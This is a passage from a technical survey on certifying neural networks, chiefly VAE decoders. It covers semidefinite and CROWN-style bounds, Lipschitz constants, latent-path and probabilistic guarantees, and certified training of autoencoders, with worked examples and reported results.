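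where v here has one entry for each activation. The software differentiates the Lagrangian once, takes the dot product with v and differentiates again. This takes roughly twice as much computation as one ordinary forward and backward pass through the network, and it runs on the same graphics processors.

Two changes reduce the memory needed. A standard interior-point solver treats the whole n-by-n matrix as unknown and at each step solves a system of equations relating its n² entries. That system has about n⁴ coefficients, or roughly 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. Taking gradient steps avoids the system and reduces the memory from n⁴ to n². Using Lanczos avoids storing the matrix as well, so the solver stores one vector of length n for each Lanczos iteration. With 200 iterations, as in one of the timing tests, that is about two million numbers for 10,000 activations.

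The weights κ are not strictly necessary, since some optimal solution always has all but the first of them equal to zero. They help during the search because U multiplies a negative eigenvalue by ½(n + 1). With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds 5 to the bound, and larger negative eigenvalues early in the search would make the bound fluctuate. The solver's code is public, and jax_verify's *SDP Verification* describes options for pushing these weights towards zero or setting them to zero partway through the search.

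Optimisation researchers already knew many of these techniques. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dathathri and colleagues objected that gradient-type methods for semidefinite programs went back to at least 2002, and the published paper credits a source from 2000 for the eigenvalue formulation. The main novelty was using passes through the network for every operation, which made the relaxation practical for networks about ten times as large as before.

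### The final check

When Lanczos returns an imperfect eigenvector, it overestimates the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M, because vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v is at least as large as that eigenvalue for any vector v of length 1. The resulting bound may be too low and so can certify a false claim.

Dathathri and colleagues therefore used Lanczos only during the search and computed every reported bound from an exact eigendecomposition. For the VAE decoder, the exact computation took about 2 hours, while a Lanczos approximation took about 0.2 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the approximate and exact bounds differed by 0.14 on average, a sizable fraction of the average gap of 0.60 between certificate and attack.

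The exact calculation also needs the full matrix, so the memory saving from n² to n applies to the search but not to the final check. For 10,000 activations the matrix takes about 0.8 gigabytes, which is manageable. Dathathri and colleagues expect that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger networks, and suggest using known limits on the Lanczos error instead. These limits hold only with high probability, so the certificate would be slightly weaker. Even the exact routine uses floating-point arithmetic, and its rounding errors could matter if a bound is very close to the threshold.

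### What the relaxation still loses

A semidefinite bound can be loose even if the solver finds the best possible weights. Take a linear decoder with three latent coordinates, each between −1 and 1, that outputs

(z₁ − z₂, z₂ − z₃, z₃ − z₁),

and let the original image be (0, 0, 0). The squared error equals

3(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)².

The relaxation gives a bound of 9 because each square is at most 1 and the square of the sum is not negative. The true maximum is 8, and it lies at a corner of the box, where each coordinate is 1 or −1. Three such numbers cannot add up to zero, so the square of their sum is at least 1. Interval bounds give 12, since each output can reach 2 or −2.

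Dathathri and colleagues measured how much of the looseness came from the relaxation and how much from their solver, using an MNIST classifier small enough for an interior-point solver to find the relaxation's best bound. Over ten images, this best bound exceeded the attack's result by 0.80 on average, and the new solver's bound was another 0.10 higher. Most of the gap therefore came from the relaxation or from the attack, and a better search for weights would have tightened the bound only slightly.

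Replacing the initial interval bounds with CROWN bounds raised the share of images certified for this classifier from 83.0 to 91.2 per cent, while 93.4 per cent survived the attack. The VAE experiment started from interval bounds, so CROWN would probably have tightened its certificates too, but the paper reports no such test.

The semidefinite method's advantage over linear programming was largest on networks trained without verification in mind. On one MNIST network trained to suit linear bounds, linear programming certified 79.4 per cent of the images and the semidefinite method certified 80.2 per cent. On a convolutional network trained only against attacks, linear programming certified 0.4 per cent and the semidefinite method 87.8 per cent, while the attack failed on 95.2 per cent of the images. Most VAE decoders are like the second network, because developers train them to produce good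 images, not to be easy to verify.

### The MNIST decoder

Dathathri and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST with a fully connected encoder and a convolutional decoder containing about 10,000 activations. For a range of radii α, they measured the share of 100 images for which they could prove that every code in the latent box gives a squared reconstruction error of at most 40.97.

They set this threshold to the median squared distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. An error of that size is equivalent to changing every pixel in a 28-by-28 image by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, or changing 41 pixels from black to white. The threshold applies to the whole reconstruction error, including the error at the posterior mean, so it allows less further change in an image that the VAE reconstructs badly.

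Because the threshold is the median, half of the images have a real image of a different digit within the permitted distance. For those images, a certificate at this threshold does not rule out a change to the code that turns a 4 into a 9.

For the same decoder, the semidefinite method certified half of the images at a radius of about 0.5, roughly 50 times the radius of about 0.01 certified with interval bounds. Some of this gain comes from tighter limits on the neurons, and some from bounding the squared error as a whole instead of adding up the worst case for each pixel.

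The paper's claim about agreement with the attack is more cautious. According to the caption of its results figure, the certified share closely matches the share that survives a projected gradient attack up to a radius of 0.1. Up to that radius, the certificate and the attack together nearly determine which images are robust. At 0.5, half of the images still have a proof, but the share that survives the attack may be considerably larger, and it is unknown whether the images that survive without a proof are robust.

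The value of 0.5 is also approximate. If half of 100 randomly chosen images pass, the true share for all MNIST images could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. This uncertainty hardly affects a fiftyfold difference in radius.

Each image took up to 7 hours on one P100, a graphics processor from 2016. At that rate, testing 100 images at a single radius could take about a month on one processor. This kind of semidefinite certificate is therefore much better suited to examining a finished model on selected inputs than to checking every code that a receiver decodes.

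### How much of the posterior the box contains

The box, with a radius of half a standard deviation, contains very few of the codes that the VAE would sample, because a single coordinate stays within that range about 38 per cent of the time and all of them must do so at once.

The probability depends on the length of the code, which Dathathri and colleagues do not state directly. In their appendix, the encoder's last layer has 16 outputs. The code has 16 coordinates if these outputs are all means, with the standard deviations computed separately, and 8 if they include both means and standard deviations. The probabilities for both cases follow.

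| Radius α | 8 coordinates | 16 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 in a billion | 3 in a billion billion |
| 0.5 | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10 million |
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 69% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% |

The box would need a radius of about 1.7 with 8 coordinates, or 2.0 with 16, to contain half of the sampled codes. The certificates at a radius of 0.5 therefore apply to an adversary who makes small changes to the posterior mean. They give almost no guarantee about the VAE's own sampling noise, even though that noise is usually harmless.

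These probabilities may slightly understate the box's effective coverage. Training often leaves some coordinates unused, and a code that falls outside the box only along unused coordinates decodes to nearly the same image as one inside it. But even if just ten of the 16 coordinates affected the output, only about 7 sampled codes in 100,000 would stay within the box along all ten.

The shape of the region also matters. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a VAE to describe realistic changes to an image, and allows every code z = μ + σ ⊙ u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, which is a ball in units of the standard deviation. With 16 coordinates, the corners of the box of radius 0.5 lie two standard deviations from the centre, so the smallest such ball around the box has ε = 2. That ball contains about 1 sampled code in 900, roughly 5,000 times as many as the box. A certificate for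 the ball would be much more useful but harder to obtain, because the ball includes changes of up to two standard deviations in a single coordinate.

A certificate about ordinary sampling would need either a region that contains most of the posterior probability, such as a support set, or a bound on the expected error instead of the largest error.

### Larger networks

The solver's memory use grows only in proportion to the network's size, so in principle it could handle a decoder with millions of neurons. But Dathathri and colleagues found that the bounds become looser as networks grow. On CIFAR-10, 53.0 per cent of images survived the attack and 39.6 per cent were certified for a network with about 10,000 activations, compared with 64.0 and 32.8 per cent for one with about 20,000. The two networks also differed slightly in their training, but another pair showed the same pattern, and in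 preliminary experiments the gap between the two percentages widened further with network size.

They concluded that larger networks would need a better relaxation or a better optimiser. Later researchers added inequalities to tighten the relaxation, or searched for low-rank solutions to solve it faster. But in *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge that even the best semidefinite solvers remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, which was already about the size of the MNIST decoder of 2020.

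### Semidefinite bounds inside CROWN

SDP-CROWN applies one idea from semidefinite relaxations to the much faster CROWN method. CROWN builds the straight lines that bound each neuron for a box of inputs, so when the permitted inputs form a Euclidean ball, it first encloses the ball in a box. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which makes the bounds correspondingly loose.

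The new method keeps the slopes of the lines and lowers their height as far as the ball allows. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in a disc of radius 1. CROWN bounds the sum of two ReLUs over the surrounding square:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

Over the disc, the 1 can be lowered to 1/√2, about 0.71. The new bound is exact where both inputs equal 1/√2. Chiu and colleagues derive the lower height from a semidefinite relaxation, but their formula has only one extra parameter per layer, so the solver doesn't have to handle a large matrix. For a single layer of n ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, they prove that their height is the best possible and can be up to √n times smaller than CROWN's.

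They tested the method on 200 images for each of nine classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images certified for three of those classifiers. The Lipschitz column uses a bound obtained by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The branch-and-bound column gives the best result from three methods that split the problem into cases.

| Model | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | CROWN with optimised slopes | Branch and bound | Lipschitz product | Full semidefinite relaxation |
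|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 53 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5 | 81.5 | 0 | 19.5 | 77.5 | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5 | 63.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | too slow |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons, and SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it. Chiu and colleagues describe their bounds as close to those of full semidefinite methods, but the first row gives little support for this. The full relaxation finished only on the network in the first row, where it certified 53 per cent of the images, against 32.5 per cent for SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues also retrained all nine networks to have small Lipschitz constants, so the results do not show how well the method works on verification-agnostic networks.

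The method would need several changes before it could replace the 2020 certificate. Its advantage is on Euclidean balls, whereas the latent box is already the kind of region for which CROWN builds its lines. The method would better suit the ball in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, and Chiu and colleagues mention perturbations of that kind as a reason to study Euclidean balls. They also note that their formula extends to ellipsoids, which would allow a different standard deviation in each coordinate. However, the method bounds a linear function of the outputs, such as the difference between two class scores, so a squared reconstruction error would need a further step. Their experiments also cover only classifiers.

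### Branch and bound

Other verifiers have tightened CROWN's bounds with branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases. The verifier splits on a neuron that could be on or off, bounds each case separately and keeps the larger bound. In the two-pixel toy decoder, after one split on the sign of z, even plain interval bounds give the exact answer of 1.

Splitting neurons does not help with looseness that comes from the squared error itself. The linear decoder ((z₁ + z₂)/2, (z₁ − z₂)/2), with z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1, has no neurons to split. Its worst squared error is 1, but interval bounds give 2. Dividing each latent coordinate at zero produces four smaller boxes and lowers the bound to 1.25. With 16 coordinates, the same division would produce 65,536 boxes, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

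VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools and reported that the best ones, as in the year before, propagated linear bounds on graphics processors and used branch and bound. First place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with optimised slopes, case splits and additional inequalities.

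The competition's networks are often much larger than the MNIST decoder, and one has 138 million parameters. Verifiers can therefore run on large networks, but they may not reach an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these classifiers. The highest failure rate for a single network was 14 per cent.

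A sound method can also give wrong answers if its software has errors. The 2026 results list eight tools with at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the tool in fourth place had 94. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to supply proofs that other software can check. Such a check is fairly simple in principle for the 2020 certificate, because anyone given λ and κ can rebuild the matrix and recompute its smallest eigenvalue.

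### Generative models in later verification work

Three sets of problems in the 2026 competition contain a generative network, but none concerns reconstruction error. In one, a generator produces an image for a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the given distance for a small range of latent codes. Another set joins an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the verifier checks the steering command. In the third, which is closest to the VAE problem, a generative model produces sheared versions of an MNIST digit from codes in a latent ball, and the verifier checks that a classifier still classifies all of them correctly.

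In all three, the generator describes a set of realistic images, and the property concerns a network that receives them. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) takes the same approach with latent variable models (LVMs), the family that includes VAEs. It argues that only verification can give a guarantee, because testing can never cover all the images that a region of latent space describes. It identifies only two earlier works that proposed ways to verify properties stated in a latent space. It also notes that poor reconstructions can affect the verdict on the network under test. A certificate on reconstruction error would address this problem directly by bounding how far the generated images can be from the original.

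Neither the SDP-CROWN experiments nor the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe include the reconstruction error of a VAE decoder, although their report lacks descriptions for some problem sets. Current tools could probably attempt to bound this error. In one competition problem about electrical power grids, the last layers of the network already compute quadratic and trigonometric formulas, because the competition's file format could not express them separately. A similar final layer in a decoder could subtract the original image and sum the squared differences, giving the verifier a single number to compare with the threshold. Running α,β-CROWN on the MNIST decoder in this form, with the same 100 images and radii, would show whether case splits can match the semidefinite bounds of 2020 in less than 7 hours per image.

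## Lipschitz constants, latent paths and expected error: other guarantees of 2018 to 2023

The certificates described so far bound the worst-case error over a latent box, one image at a time. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers also proved limits on how fast a decoder's output can change, on what a decoder produces along a straight path between two codes, and on how often a network fails when its latent variables are random. Some of these guarantees take seconds to compute instead of hours, and others suit the VAE's own noise better than a small box does. None of these studies certified the reconstruction error of a VAE.

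### Enclosing the decoder's slopes in a zonotope

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function can be. If a decoder has Lipschitz constant L over a latent box, moving the code a distance t within the box changes the output by at most L·t. The constant depends on the steepest point in the box, so a proof has to bound the decoder Jacobian J(z) at every code z in the box.

Most earlier methods either handled only single-output networks or did not scale to large ones. Jordan and Dimakis wanted a method for image decoders, which have hundreds or thousands of outputs. They avoid the full Jacobian by working with products of the form J(z)ᵀu, where u assigns a weight to each pixel. This vector-Jacobian product gives the rate at which the weighted sum of the pixels changes with each latent coordinate, and backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes it routinely.

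They measure a change in the code by its largest coordinate and a change in the output by the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels. For these two measures,

L = max ‖J(z)ᵀu‖₁ over all z in the box and all u with entries between −1 and 1,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

Their method, ZLip, encloses all these products in a zonotope, which is a set of the form

{c + Ey : every entry of y lies between −1 and 1}.

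The vector c is the centre of the zonotope, and each column of the matrix E is a direction in which it extends. If every column points along an axis, the zonotope is a box. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a square standing on one corner. An affine layer with weights W and offset b turns c into Wc + b and E into WE, so the image of a zonotope is exactly another zonotope.

ZLip first passes a zonotope forwards from the latent box to find the range of each neuron's input. These ranges limit the slope of each ReLU, which is 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off, and otherwise somewhere from 0 to 1. ZLip then passes a second zonotope backwards, starting with the cube of all permitted vectors u and multiplying it at each layer by the transposed weights and the possible slopes.

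When a slope is uncertain, ZLip approximates its product with the entry. If an entry v lies between −1 and 1 and the slope is between 0 and 1, their product is always within ½ of v/2, so ZLip halves the entry and adds a new column to E to cover the error of up to ½ in either direction. After the last step, the zonotope contains every vector-Jacobian product. Finding the largest ℓ1 norm in a zonotope is NP-hard, so ZLip bounds it with a linear program that can be solved in time proportional to the number of entries in E.

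In the two-pixel toy decoder, with outputs ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), the true Lipschitz constant is 1 because the two neurons are never on together. ZLip returns 2 because it stores the possible slopes as a box, which allows both neurons to be on.

### The constants for trained decoders

Jordan and Dimakis tested six VAE decoders on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10, using boxes of radius 0.05 around the codes of test images. Fast-Lip, which passes intervals forward and backward through the network, was the only other useful method they found that could handle so many outputs at this scale. The average bounds for four of the MNIST decoders were as follows.

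| Decoder | ZLip | Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected | 681 | 6,300 |
| Medium, fully connected | 2,390 | 1,060,000 |
| Large, fully connected | 6,560 | 57,100,000 |
| Convolutional | 875 | 35,800 |

On CIFAR-10, Fast-Lip's bounds were about 3 times as high as ZLip's for the small decoder and over 2,000 times as high for the large one. ZLip took about one to three seconds per MNIST image on an ordinary processor, while Fast-Lip took a few milliseconds.

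At a radius of 0.05, a constant of 681 limits the total pixel change to 34, or about 0.04 per pixel in a 28-by-28 image. Fast-Lip's constant for the medium decoder allows a total change of 53,000, which guarantees nothing, since 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can change by at most 784. ZLip's constant for the large decoder allows 328, or about 0.42 per pixel, so it rules out very little.

The forward zonotopes matter most in large decoders. For the large MNIST decoder at a radius of 0.1, replacing them with boxes made the bound about 1,360 times looser on average, while replacing only the backward zonotopes made it about 27 times looser.

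The experiments include no lower bounds on the VAEs' true Lipschitz constants, so it is unclear how close ZLip came to them. On a small classifier with two inputs, ZLip's bound was 422 at a radius of 0.05, close to a sampling-based estimate of 361. At a radius of 1, the bound was 5,810 and the estimate was 904. ZLip's bounds for decoders probably also become looser over large boxes.

### From a Lipschitz constant to an error bound

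If L measures both changes by Euclidean distance, and every code in the region lies within distance r of the posterior mean μ, the triangle inequality gives

‖s − D(z)‖² ≤ (‖s − D(μ)‖ + L·r)².

A single Lipschitz constant for the decoder over a latent region also gives a bound for every smaller radius and limits the difference between any two reconstructions from the region. Its product with a Lipschitz constant for the encoder's mean limits how far a change to the input can move the decoded mean, a property which Lipschitz-constrained training uses.

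The formula is often looser than a direct bound on the error because it applies the steepest slope over the whole distance from μ to the edge of the region. Suppose a decoder outputs one pixel, which stays at 0 until z reaches 0.9 and then rises with a slope of 10, reaching 1 at z = 1. If the original pixel is 0, μ is 0 and z can move by up to 1, the largest squared error is 1. The Lipschitz formula gives (0 + 10 × 1)² = 100, whereas even plain interval bounds give the exact answer.

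The formula also assumes that the output moves directly away from the original image, the direction that increases the error most. A semidefinite certificate can account for the actual direction because it bounds the error relative to the original image itself.

Converting between distance measures loosens the bound further. No pixel can change by more than 1, so if the absolute changes total 34, the squared changes total at most 34 and the Euclidean distance is at most 5.8. If the small MNIST decoder had a squared error of 12 at the mean code, ZLip's constant would give a certified upper bound on the squared error of (3.5 + 5.8)², or about 86. That is more than twice the threshold of 40.97 that Dathathri and colleagues used for their own MNIST decoder.

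The radius of 0.05 is in absolute latent units. A user could obtain a Lipschitz constant for a latent box by multiplying each column of the decoder's first weight matrix by the matching σ, so that one unit of the new code equals one standard deviation. Jordan and Dimakis did not test this.

### Following the decoder along a line

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) certified a decoder's outputs along the straight segment between two latent codes. Moving along such a segment often changes the decoded image gradually, for example by turning a head from left to right.

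A ReLU decoder maps the segment to a chain of straight pieces, with a corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the toy decoder, the segment from z = −1 to z = 1 becomes a path from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 0). The verifier can compute this path exactly by finding its corners.

A convex relaxation that contains (0, 1) and (1, 0) must also contain their average, (0.5, 0.5), even though the decoder never produces it. For faces, the average is an image of two heads laid over each other, and a proof that uses the relaxation has to cover that image too.

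Exact tracking can produce too many pieces for a large decoder. ApproxLine, by Mirman and colleagues, therefore replaces groups of short, neighbouring pieces with boxes and propagates these using interval arithmetic. The result is still sound, and the user can choose how many pieces to keep.

ApproxLine can also bound a probability. Suppose that every code on the toy segment is equally likely, the original image is (0, 0), and we want the probability that the squared error is at most 0.25. The squared error is z², so the true probability is 0.5. If ApproxLine has replaced the piece from (0, 0) to (1, 0) with a box, it records that half of the probability lies somewhere in the box. The piece that is still exact contributes 0.25 and the box contributes between 0 and 0.5, so the method proves that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Sampling could give a closer estimate, but there would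 be some chance that the stated interval is wrong.

### Faces that keep their attributes

Mirman and colleagues tested VAEs and another kind of autoencoder, CycleAE, on CelebA faces. The decoder had about 74,000 neurons, and a separate classifier with about 25,000 neurons detected 40 attributes, such as baldness. They aimed to prove that an attribute detected at one end of the segment stays the same along all of it, or along a stated share.

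For 100 pairs of matching faces and a CycleAE with 32 latent dimensions, ApproxLine computed upper and lower bounds on the average share that differed by less than 0.002, in under 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, and sampling at 99.99 per cent confidence often ran out of time. On an MNIST VAE with 50 latent dimensions, exact tracking succeeded but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Two zonotope-based verifiers were fast but proved nothing.

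In another test, the segment ran between the codes of a face and its mirror image. For each of four autoencoders, two of them VAEs, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole segment. Mirman and colleagues also added a "moustache" vector to the code of one face, much as the attack in *LatentPoison* adds a vector that changes a smile. They proved that 30 attributes never changed and the "no beard" attribute kept its value for between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the segment. Each test used a single face, so the results show how precise the bounds are more than how robust the models are.

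Mirman and colleagues certified only attributes, which can stay the same while many pixels change, but a path guarantee could also cover reconstruction error with little extra work. On each exact piece, the decoder's output moves in a straight line, so its squared distance from a fixed image is largest at one end of the piece. The worst-case error on the whole segment is therefore the largest error at the end of any piece, and computing it requires no relaxation of the square.

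A segment also leaves out almost all of a latent box. In 16 dimensions, a box has 65,536 corners, and a segment from its centre reaches only one of them. Suppose the decoder is linear and all 16 coordinates change its output by equal amounts along the same line. The squared change at a randomly chosen corner is then, on average, one sixteenth of the largest in the box. A path certificate is appropriate when an attacker can add only multiples of one known vector, but it does not cover an attacker who can choose the direction.

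### Limits on the probability of failure

A worst-case guarantee over all codes is nearly useless for a model that draws its code from a Gaussian. In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) point out that extreme codes may produce nonsense even though they almost never occur. They propose instead to prove that, for every permitted value of the model's other inputs, an output breaks a limit with probability at most ε.

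Their proof starts with a box of latent codes. Using Lagrange multipliers, they find a linear function g + ν·z that is at least as large as the amount by which the output exceeds its limit, for every code z in the box. If z is standard Gaussian, this linear function is Gaussian too, and the chance that it is positive has an exact formula. Adding the chance that z falls outside the box gives

P(failure) ≤ P(N > −g/‖ν‖) + P(z outside the box),

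where N is a standard Gaussian number. If g is −3 and ν has length 1, the first term is about 0.13 per cent. If the box misses 1 per cent of codes, the total is about 1.1 per cent. With 16 latent coordinates, such a box must extend about 3.4 standard deviations in each direction. A wider box lowers the second term but usually raises the first, so Dvijotham and colleagues adjust the box and the multipliers together by gradient descent.

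They say the method applies to VAEs, but they tested it only on a neural process, a model that predicts an unknown function from a few of its values. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and they proved bounds on its predictions that hold with probability at least 99 per cent.

The theorem also covers only linear limits on the output. It could bound one pixel of a reconstruction, but not the squared error directly. Bounding every pixel of an MNIST image from above and below would take 1,568 separate guarantees, and their failure probabilities could add up.

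The original objection does not apply to worst-case claims over a bounded latent box, because the box excludes the extreme codes. Such claims are also still needed if someone tampers with the code, because an adversary can choose codes that random sampling almost never produces.

### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, proposed certifying a VAE's expected reconstruction error. They argued that this naturally extends the 2020 certificate, because in practice the decoder receives random codes, not just codes close to the mean.

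In the 2020 certificate, each multiplier is a single number. In a random network, the constraints link whole probability distributions, since the distribution of values at one layer determines the distribution at the next. Berrada and colleagues therefore assign a separate multiplier to every possible value x of layer k, which makes the multiplier a function, λₖ(x). If c(x) is the error of the final output x, and K is the last layer, their bound on the expected error is the sum of three parts:

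1. the largest average of λ₁ at the first layer, over all permitted input distributions;
2. for each layer k from 1 to K − 1, the maximum over x of E[λₖ₊₁(next value) | x] − λₖ(x);
3. the maximum over x of c(x) − λ_K(x).

The function λₖ(x) can be read as a forecast of the final error when layer k has the value x. The first term of the formula is the average forecast at the start, and the other terms add the largest amount by which each forecast could be too low. The sum is an upper bound for any choice of the functions λₖ. If every forecast equals the true expected error from that point on, the added terms are all zero and the bound is exact.

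Finding the perfect functions is as hard as the original problem, so a practical verifier has to use a simpler family of functions. For networks without randomness, linear functions give the same bounds as linear relaxations, and quadratic functions can reproduce the semidefinite relaxation.

For the toy decoder, a quadratic forecast gives a tighter bound on the average error than any linear forecast. Let z be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the original image be (0, 0), so that the error is z² and its average is 1/3. With a linear forecast a + bz, the average forecast is a, and the largest correction is the maximum of z² − a − bz, which is 1 + |b| − a. These add up to a bound of 1 + |b|, so no linear forecast improves on the worst-case error of 1. The quadratic forecast z² needs no correction and gives the true average, 1/3.

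Berrada and colleagues tested only classifiers. On an MNIST classifier with random weights, their method certified 74.6 per cent of images, compared with 60.2 per cent for an earlier method, but took nearly nine minutes longer per image. In a test of whether a network recognises unfamiliar images under random noise, linear multipliers gave a guaranteed detection score of 5.6 per cent. Adding an exponential term to the first multiplier raised the score to 23.2 per cent. They include the VAE only in an appendix, in a formula that requires the expected reconstruction error to stay below a threshold for every input in a chosen set.

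Their method also needs random values with a limited range, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. For the classifier with random weights, they cut off the Gaussian at three standard deviations. Doing the same for a VAE with 16 latent coordinates would exclude about 4 per cent of codes. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, a 28-by-28 reconstruction can have an error of up to 784, so the excluded codes could add as much as 33 to the expected error. Cutting off at five standard deviations would reduce this to less than 0.01, but the limits on each neuron would have to hold over a much wider box. Berrada and colleagues say that their guarantees depend heavily on how tight those limits are.

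### Latent balls as sets of realistic images

Bounds on decoders also matter when a verifier uses a region of latent space to describe the realistic images that a classifier must handle. It is hard to write a formula for every way a photograph's lighting might change, but a generative model can learn such changes from examples.

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter train a conditional VAE on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. The decoder receives an original image and a latent code that describes the change from that image to the other one in the pair. A ball of latent codes then defines a set of altered images.

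They prove that this set contains a close approximation of a real altered image if the VAE has learned that pair well. Suppose the squared error averages 0.9 over all codes from the posterior, and a region holds 90 per cent of the posterior probability. At least one code in the region must have an error of 1 or less, because otherwise the average would be above 0.9. The theorem also gives a radius for a ball that contains such a code. The radius depends on how far the posterior lies from the prior.

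This proof guarantees one good code but does not limit the bad ones. As in ordinary VAE training, the average error can be low even when a few errors are very large.

Their measurements have the same limitation, since they don't cover the worst image in the ball. For rotated, shifted and skewed MNIST digits, the approximation error was 0.11 for the best code found in the ball and 0.54 on average over random codes. Some increase is natural, because a random code may represent a different rotation from the one in the test image.

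Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use latent segments instead of balls. They adapt a generative model so that separate directions in latent space control separate features, such as weather or whether the eyes are open, and each feature changes continuously along its direction. All versions of an image with one altered feature then lie on a segment. This makes exact verification practical, because the computation it needs grows polynomially instead of exponentially. For geometric changes such as rotation, Yuan and colleagues report that their description of the altered images is about 60 per cent tighter than the best earlier ones.

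Such a result is exact only for the images that the generative model produces. A robust classifier may fail the check if the decoder produces nonsensical images from part of the region, and a fragile classifier may pass if the region omits a realistic change. A certified bound on the decoder's error would help with the first problem, which Hanspal and Lomuscio also acknowledge in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*. Addressing the second problem requires evidence about real images, because no bound on the decoder can reveal a change that the model never learned.

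## Training autoencoders to be certifiable, 2020 to 2025

The methods described so far are for proving properties of a decoder that is already trained. Certified training instead computes a provable bound at every training step and adjusts the network to improve it, so that even simple bounds work well on the trained network.

The adversary now changes the input instead of the code. Each permitted input has its own posterior mean and standard deviation, so the decoder's input can come from any of a set of latent distributions. Suppose that, over all permitted changes to an image, the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian code ranges from 0 to 1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2. Gaussians are unbounded, so no finite interval contains every possible code. A guarantee must therefore apply either to the average over the noise or to the codes that occur with high probability.

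### A lower bound on the training objective

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, proposed what they describe as the first provably robust training method for deep generative models. Their adversary changes each pixel by up to ρ to try to make the VAE assign the image a low probability. They left the opposite attack, which makes an unusual image look normal to the model, for future work.

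The training objective never exceeds the log-probability of an image, so a lower bound on the objective over all permitted changes is also a lower bound on the log-probability of every altered image. To compute such a bound, Condessa and Kolter use interval propagation to pass the interval from s − ρ to s + ρ through the encoder, which gives a range for each coordinate of the mean and the standard deviation. The KL term is a sum of convex functions of these coordinates, and each function is largest at one end of its range, so checking the ends gives the term's exact maximum over the ranges.

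The reconstruction term also depends on the noise. For a fixed noise vector ε, each coordinate of the code z = μ + σ ⊙ ε lies in an interval too. If a coordinate has a mean between 0.4 and 0.6, a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2, and a noise value of −2, its code lies between 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0 and 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Propagating these intervals through the decoder gives an upper limit on the squared error for that noise vector. The average of these limits over all noise vectors is an upper limit on the expected error.

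Gaussian noise is unbounded, so Berrada and colleagues had to cut off the distribution. Condessa and Kolter avoid this problem by fixing the noise before they compute the intervals. However, they estimate the average by sampling, so their reported values are estimates of a sound bound, with some sampling error.

The bound is also loose for a reason specific to this problem. The reconstruction error here compares the output with the altered image. If the adversary brightens a pixel, the decoder usually brightens it too, but the interval calculation allows the pixel to brighten while its reconstruction darkens.

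Training maximises the lower bound instead of the ordinary VAE objective. The two are the same when ρ = 0. The table gives test results for models with 50 latent dimensions. Each certified bound uses the radius its model was trained with.

| Training radius ρ | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.4 | −28.4 | −76.1 | −76.1 |
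| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

Condessa and Kolter also attacked ten MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The attack lowered the ordinary VAE's objective from −28.3 to −114.0, but lowered the objective of the model trained at 0.1 only from −41.3 to −50.1. The second model's certified bound, averaged over the whole test set, is −54.5. This is close to the attacked value on those ten digits, so interval bounds can be fairly tight on a network trained to suit them. The table gives no certified bound for the ordinary VAE at a positive radius, so it does not show how much training improved the bound.

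Images decoded from random codes got worse as the training radius grew. The MNIST digits lost sharpness, and the CIFAR-10 images became blurs.

### The r-robustness margin

A bound on likelihood does not directly limit how far a reconstruction moves. Camuto and colleagues defined r-robustness as the requirement that the reconstruction stay within distance r more often than not. Their margin measures how large a change to the input can be before this requirement fails.

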